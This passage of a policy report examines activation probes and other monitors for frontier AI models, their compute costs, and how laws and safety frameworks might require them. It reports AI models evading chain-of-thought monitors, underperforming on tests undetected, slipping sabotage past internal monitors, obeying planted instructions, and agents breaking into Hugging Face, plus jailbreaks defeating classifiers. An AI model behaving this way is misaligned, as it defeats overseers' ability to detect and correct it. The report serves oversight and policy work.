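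| Google | Gemini | Cyber | Under 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model classifier |

The source for the Claude Opus 5 entry is NeuralTrust, a security company, which describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier.

These compute figures aren't comparable. Anthropic's figure is the compute used by its whole system, including the second check, as a share of the model's compute. Google's figure, from Kramár and colleagues, compares a probe with an alternative that uses more compute, so outsiders can't work out how much Google's complete system adds. OpenAI's misalignment monitor has a "significant compute cost", which for the notional developer could mean $100 million or $1 billion.

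OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's complete misuse monitor caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. As with SecureBio's results, how much the activation classifiers contributed is unknown.

OpenAI also describes two gaps in Astra's misalignment monitor that extra compute would not close. The monitor doesn't run on Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, because models can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On some requests through another interface, it can send an alert but can't pause the task, because no lasting identifier connects the requests.

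### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Recent models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before answering, and a monitor can check it for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI first applied this monitoring to Astra inside the company, then extended it in September 2026 to all external use that involves tools. OpenAI also reported that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

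Part of the evidence comes from tests of whether a model can control what it writes while reasoning, for example when told to alternate upper- and lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

In one test, researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. The model wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A monitor reading that text would have had no information about how Astra reached its answer, because the reasoning took place in the activations.

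Astra could also underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI had mostly instructed it to evade them, so these results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra stayed within its authorised limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers had already called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Monitoring only a model's actions may not be an adequate substitute. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning.

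All this strengthens the case for adding activation monitors as another safeguard. A model that can control its written reasoning may not be able to control its activations, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. According to the card, Astra's external misalignment monitor reads reasoning, actions and conversation text. But OpenAI has elsewhere described activation classifiers that run on every token, so it may already use both kinds of monitor.

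It is unclear whether probes can detect misalignment reliably. Developers have many examples of people asking for malware but few of models secretly sabotaging their work, and models told to sabotage their work may produce different activations from models that do so unprompted. Gao's probe for detecting agents that obey planted instructions missed every real case at a strict threshold.

The benefit also depends on whether the two monitors miss the same cases. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor catches 80% of misaligned actions and a probe catches 50%. Together they catch 90% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if the probe catches nothing new. A developer could measure this overlap on existing sabotage tests with almost no extra compute. If the probe catches cases the other monitor misses, both should run on all the traffic instead of in a cascade.

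### Is cost still an obstacle?

For large developers, compute is no longer a good reason to leave a model unmonitored. The arithmetic for 1,000 probes would cost the notional developer $1.1 million, and a complete system like Anthropic's would take about 1% of its inference budget. The developer could still cite engineering problems, since published latency tests of safety probes stop at 124 billion parameters and Zhang and colleagues' fast system doesn't support models split across several GPUs. But three large developers have evidently found ways to deploy probes.

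Overhead was arguably never the main obstacle to monitoring. OpenAI, for example, ran text classifiers on GPT-5.5 and earlier models before it had activation classifiers, and it accepts using a significant amount of compute to monitor Astra for misalignment. Low-overhead probes may also create false confidence.

OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6, but the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live verdicts, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the testers reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

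This objection is strongest for the most dangerous uses, where developers were already willing to pay for expensive monitors. Cost matters more for smaller companies and for lesser harms such as fraud, which few developers would accept a 25% overhead to catch.

The risk of false confidence depends on what the developer removes when it adds a probe. If a classifier used to run on every conversation and now runs only on the 5.5% that a probe escalates, the developer could spend some of the savings on random audits of the rest. Sending 4% of the cleared conversations to a classifier that uses a quarter of the model's compute would add about 1% to the compute bill, or $100 million a year for the notional developer, and would help estimate how much the probe misses.

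### Capable models get cheaper

Smaller models can have dangerous capabilities too. Nineteen days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative, and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model. OpenAI treats both as having High capability, the level below Critical, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Similarly, in *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic's Opus 5 is closer on dangerous tasks to the more capable Mythos 5 than to its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

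On a smaller model such as Qwen2.5-7B, 1,000 one-layer probes would still add only about 0.047% to compute, compared with 0.011% on the 72B model. The overhead of the second check increases more, since a fixed-size classifier that adds 1% to a large model's compute would add 5% on a model that needs a fifth as much compute per token. The overhead could rise further if the smaller model's probe is less accurate and escalates more traffic.

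A linear probe therefore takes too little compute to explain why OpenAI left its cheapest model without activation classifiers. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't have them, and GPT-6 Luna launched with the same safeguards. OpenAI says safeguards vary within the GPT-5.6 family because the models' capabilities do, and text classifiers still screen Luna's conversations. But GPT-6 Luna is also easier to jailbreak. In a test without production safeguards, it resisted 73.0% of jailbreaks aimed at severe biological harm, compared with 81.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 98.2% for Astra.

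## What should laws and safety frameworks require of activation monitoring?

The main laws and agreements on frontier AI require developers to manage severe risks, and some also require outside checks, but they leave the method open and none requires activation monitoring. Probes are cheap enough that large developers could afford to comply with a stricter rule. But a rule that only required a probe would achieve little, because a developer could comply with one that detects almost nothing. A better rule would require a minimum detection rate at a stated false positive rate, and let developers use probes wherever they are the cheapest way to reach it.

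### What current rules ask for

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk, but it doesn't name a monitoring method. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory text, lists monitoring after release as one example of what providers should do.

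The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission an adequate alternative. Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers monitoring after release. The examples include logging inputs and outputs, and watching things outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought. Activations would fit that description, but the Code doesn't list them. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks, and one of its examples is filtering inputs and outputs.

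The Code mentions activations only in its rules for evaluations. Evaluation teams, including independent ones, should have access to activations "as appropriate". That access helps them test a model, but these rules don't require anyone to monitor live traffic.

Developers that sign the Code must also write their own safety frameworks. Each framework defines levels of risk and gives a "high-level description" of the safeguards the developer would need at each level. A developer could therefore promise monitoring without stating whether the monitor checks text or activations, how much traffic it covers or how much overhead it adds.

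In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law, SB 315, largely follows the other two. Developers must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report serious incidents. None of these duties specifies how to monitor a deployed model, and none concerns activations or monitoring overhead.

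Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors will check compliance with the law and assess the developer's internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. These controls are company procedures, not model internals. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. An auditor could presumably check that an activation monitor was running, but only if the developer's framework had promised one.

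The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company also agreed to have its controls checked by an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to make sure they work. These commitments don't mention activations or monitoring overhead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

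The rules also differ on internal use, which matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. The Code's monitoring measure starts when a model goes on the market, although the Code requires safeguards throughout the model's life. The White House accord explicitly covers training. Illinois requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

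Only the European rules discuss proportionality, and they tie it to risk instead of cost. Article 56 of the EU AI Act calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. The Code adds that managing these risks merits "significant investment of time and resources". It also gives credit to developers that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A developer could use this provision to justify replacing a text classifier with a probe that works as well and uses less compute, but not to justify having no monitor.

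The Code provides a stronger argument for requiring some effective monitor than for requiring a probe. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art". A regulator might argue that this indirectly requires activation monitoring, because three large developers have run activation monitors on live traffic. But a text classifier can also be state of the art, and in some tests it is more accurate.

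### Who can attach a monitor?

A probe needs activations, so only someone who runs the model, or has the cooperation of whoever runs it, can attach one.

| Party | Can read activations? | Can monitor live traffic with a probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company hosting a closed model | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it |
| Business using the model through an API | No | No |
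| Independent evaluator or auditor | If the developer grants access | Usually not |
| European Commission | Can request access for an evaluation | Not routinely |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, on their own copy |

A business that uses a model through an API normally receives only the model's output. The business can check this text with a classifier, or run it through an open model and probe that model's activations. The second option takes an extra forward pass, so the probe no longer saves compute. A duty to monitor activations would therefore have to fall on the developer or host.

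The Commission has more power than a private auditor. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed internal access, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Experts with the weights could run the model and read its activations themselves, which would let them test a probe but not continuously monitor customers' conversations.

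Auditors can test whether a monitor works without access to activations. They can send it harmful and harmless requests and compare its verdicts with the right answers, provided the developer lets them see the verdicts. They can also check for silent failures, such as a hook that never runs. If a monitor fails to score a random 1% of requests, an auditor who sends 300 test requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one back without a score. The test requests have to go through the same servers and interfaces as real traffic, or the test could miss the failure.

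Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way. A law could require developers to publish a probe with each model, and Ant Group has already trained its probe for 29 open models. The law could also require companies that host open models for other people to monitor activations, since they can read them just as a closed model's developer can. But private copies would remain unmonitored, because the law couldn't make a criminal run the probe.

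### Requiring activation monitoring above a threshold

The simplest rule would require activation monitoring for every hosted model above a certain level of training compute or capability. An inspector could verify that the monitor was on without deciding how accurate it should be. The rule would also preserve a source of evidence if models' written reasoning became less informative, as OpenAI has reported for Astra. The Code already lists a less legible chain of thought as an example of what developers should report to the EU's AI Office.

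The rule would be very cheap to satisfy, which is also its main weakness. For the hypothetical developer with a $10 billion inference budget, one linear probe costs about $1,100 a year, and a probe with random weights would cost the same and detect nothing. The rule would also push developers towards probes even where a text classifier works better, and would remain in force if a better method replaced both.

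The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a dense model with 70 billion parameters would pass that threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. At that size, a one-layer linear probe adds about 0.00001% to compute, so regulators have no reason to set the threshold higher because of the probe's overhead.

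They may have other reasons. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and they suggest raising the threshold or taking capabilities into account.

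A capability threshold would match the danger more closely, since cheap models such as GPT-6 Luna can also be dangerous. The Code already requires developers to define risk levels by capability, so a regulator could attach monitoring duties to those levels. But developers run many of the capability tests themselves, and a model may deliberately underperform on them.

### Requiring a level of detection

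A regulator could instead specify what a monitor has to achieve. For example, it might have to catch at least 90% of requests for help with biological weapons in a secret test set, while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless traffic. The rule has to limit false alarms because a monitor that flags everything catches every harmful request. Developers could comply with a probe, a text classifier or a cascade.

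The Code already requires developers to test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks and other attacks. This approach would add a minimum result for those tests. It would also let developers use methods that need less compute, without assuming that those methods work.

The regulator would need good test data for each kind of harm. Measuring a detection rate of about 95% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 harmful examples. Experts could write that many requests about weapons or malware, but examples of AI agents misbehaving are much scarcer. Gao's test of agents that obeyed planted instructions had only 38 positive cases, so a measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to use for a pass mark.

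A monitor that passes the test may still raise far more false alarms on real traffic than its threshold was meant to allow, so an auditor should also measure false alarms on a sample of live traffic. The auditor would have to keep the test set secret, or developers could tune their monitors to it. Attackers will adapt too, so the auditor would have to update the test set and hire people to attack the system directly.

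Requiring developers to detect harms would cost far more than requiring them to run a probe, because most would need a second check. The notional developer would pay about $100 million a year for a system like Anthropic's, and perhaps $800 million if the probe had to escalate a third of traffic to the second check. Regulators should therefore set a separate standard for each harm, after measuring how many false alarms and escalations that standard would cause.

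### Disclosure only, or no specific rule

A disclosure rule would let the developer choose its monitor but require it to publish the results. This would be cheap, since running the developer's largest model on 64 GPUs for a week to time it with and without the monitor would cost about $21,500 in computing time at $2 per GPU-hour. Regulators would get the comparable measurements they need to set a detection standard later, and customers could compare how often different companies wrongly flag harmless requests.

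Much of the process for reporting monitoring results already exists. Illinois requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that developers can include required details about a model in a system card. Monitoring results could be added to that card without creating a new kind of document.

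However, disclosure alone doesn't improve a weak monitor, because a developer could publish a poor detection rate and change nothing. Publishing too much could also help attackers, for example by revealing which layer a probe reads or what score triggers an alarm. The Code lets developers remove such details from public summaries, while the AI Office receives the full model reports.

The case against a specific rule is that the technology changes quickly and large developers are already adopting probes. General duties to manage risk can apply to methods that nobody has invented yet. Legislators who wrote a detailed rule in 2025 might have required a text classifier on all traffic, which would have prevented developers from switching to a cascade that uses less compute.

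But developers also have reasons to monitor less than they should. A false alarm can lose them a customer, while other people bear much of the harm from a missed attack. Voluntary monitoring can leave gaps too, as it did in the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Cost probably doesn't explain that gap, because OpenAI already had the safeguards.

On balance, the evidence favours a detection requirement for biological, chemical and cyber misuse by customers of the most capable hosted models. Experts can write test cases for these harms, and large developers can afford the second check. For misaligned agents, disclosure is the better first step because nobody yet has enough examples to set a fair minimum standard. Regulators could still require developers to monitor internal agents in some way, since the incidents of 2026 showed that internal use can harm outsiders.

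### Is "too expensive" a credible ground for exemption?

The compute needed to run a probe isn't a credible reason to exempt the largest models from monitoring requirements. A complete monitoring system adds more overhead, but how much depends heavily on how the developer builds it. A regulator should therefore ask which parts of the system account for the overhead.

A developer whose text classifier takes too much compute could run a probe first and use the classifier only on text the probe flags. A developer whose system extracts activations slowly could switch to better software. A claim of an engineering problem is more believable for a model split across many GPUs, because few measurements of such systems have been published. In that case, the regulator could grant a temporary exemption on condition that the developer measured the slowdown and used another monitor in the meantime.

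False alarms are a better objection. If a monitor keeps interrupting legitimate security research, that could justify changing the threshold or interrupting vetted users less often. It wouldn't justify leaving the traffic unmonitored, because a developer can score a conversation without blocking it.

Small companies have the strongest case for an exemption, since some costs don't shrink with traffic. A $1.4 million search for jailbreaks, like the one estimated for GPT-5.6, is 0.014% of a $10 billion inference budget but 14% of a $10 million one. An exemption should therefore depend on company size, not model size, as it does in the Illinois audit requirement, which has a $500 million revenue threshold. If a company at that threshold spent half its revenue on inference, a monitoring system that added 1% to inference costs would cost it $2.5 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue.

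Exempting a small company wouldn't make its model less dangerous, though. If the model could give serious help to someone making a weapon, a regulator could provide shared test sets and labelled examples, or require the company to serve the model through a host that already has a monitor. The Code supports this kind of sharing, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with parts of the Code.

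### What a comparable disclosure would contain

None of the rules above specifies how to report a monitor's overhead. The following list is a suggestion, based on what readers need to compare published figures. The example entries use invented numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Denominator | The monitored model's own compute and latency on the same traffic, without the monitor |
| Model | 100 billion active parameters, 400 billion in total |
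| Probe | Linear, one layer, scores every prompt and reply token |
| Load | 64 requests at once on eight GPUs, with 4,000-token prompts and 500-token replies |
| Added compute | 0.9%, almost all from the second check |
| Added latency | Time to first token 1.0%; inter-token latency 0.4%, or 1.1% for the slowest 1% of requests |
| Lost throughput | 0.7% |
| Memory | 2 GB per machine |
| Escalation rate | 4% of requests, containing 6% of tokens |
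| Detection | 90% of cyber test cases at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
| Coverage | All public traffic and all internal agents that use tools |

Laws and safety frameworks must first specify what a monitor's overhead is measured against, because the same overhead can look small or large depending on the comparison. Google's and Anthropic's published figures can't be compared directly for this reason. Developers should report active as well as total parameters.

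The escalation rate should be reported for tokens as well as requests, because suspicious conversations may be longer than average. In the example, the second check uses 15% as much compute per token as the model, so checking 6% of tokens adds 0.9% to the model's compute. Using the 4% of requests instead would give 0.6%, which understates the added compute by a third.

Developers should report detection results for the probe alone and for the whole system, with a separate figure for each kind of harm. They should also state who wrote the test cases, whether the attackers could adapt to the monitor, and whether the false positive rate comes from live traffic or a test set. Without these details, a developer could make its overhead look low by setting the alarm threshold so high that the probe sends little traffic to the second check and misses most attacks.

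Developers that don't want to publish their models' sizes could publish the percentages and give the dimensions to an auditor in confidence. In the EU, developers that follow the Code must already keep detailed descriptions of their models' architecture and safeguards in case the AI Office requests them. The Office could use these to calculate a linear probe's share of compute, then ask for timings if the developer claimed that monitoring added too much overhead.
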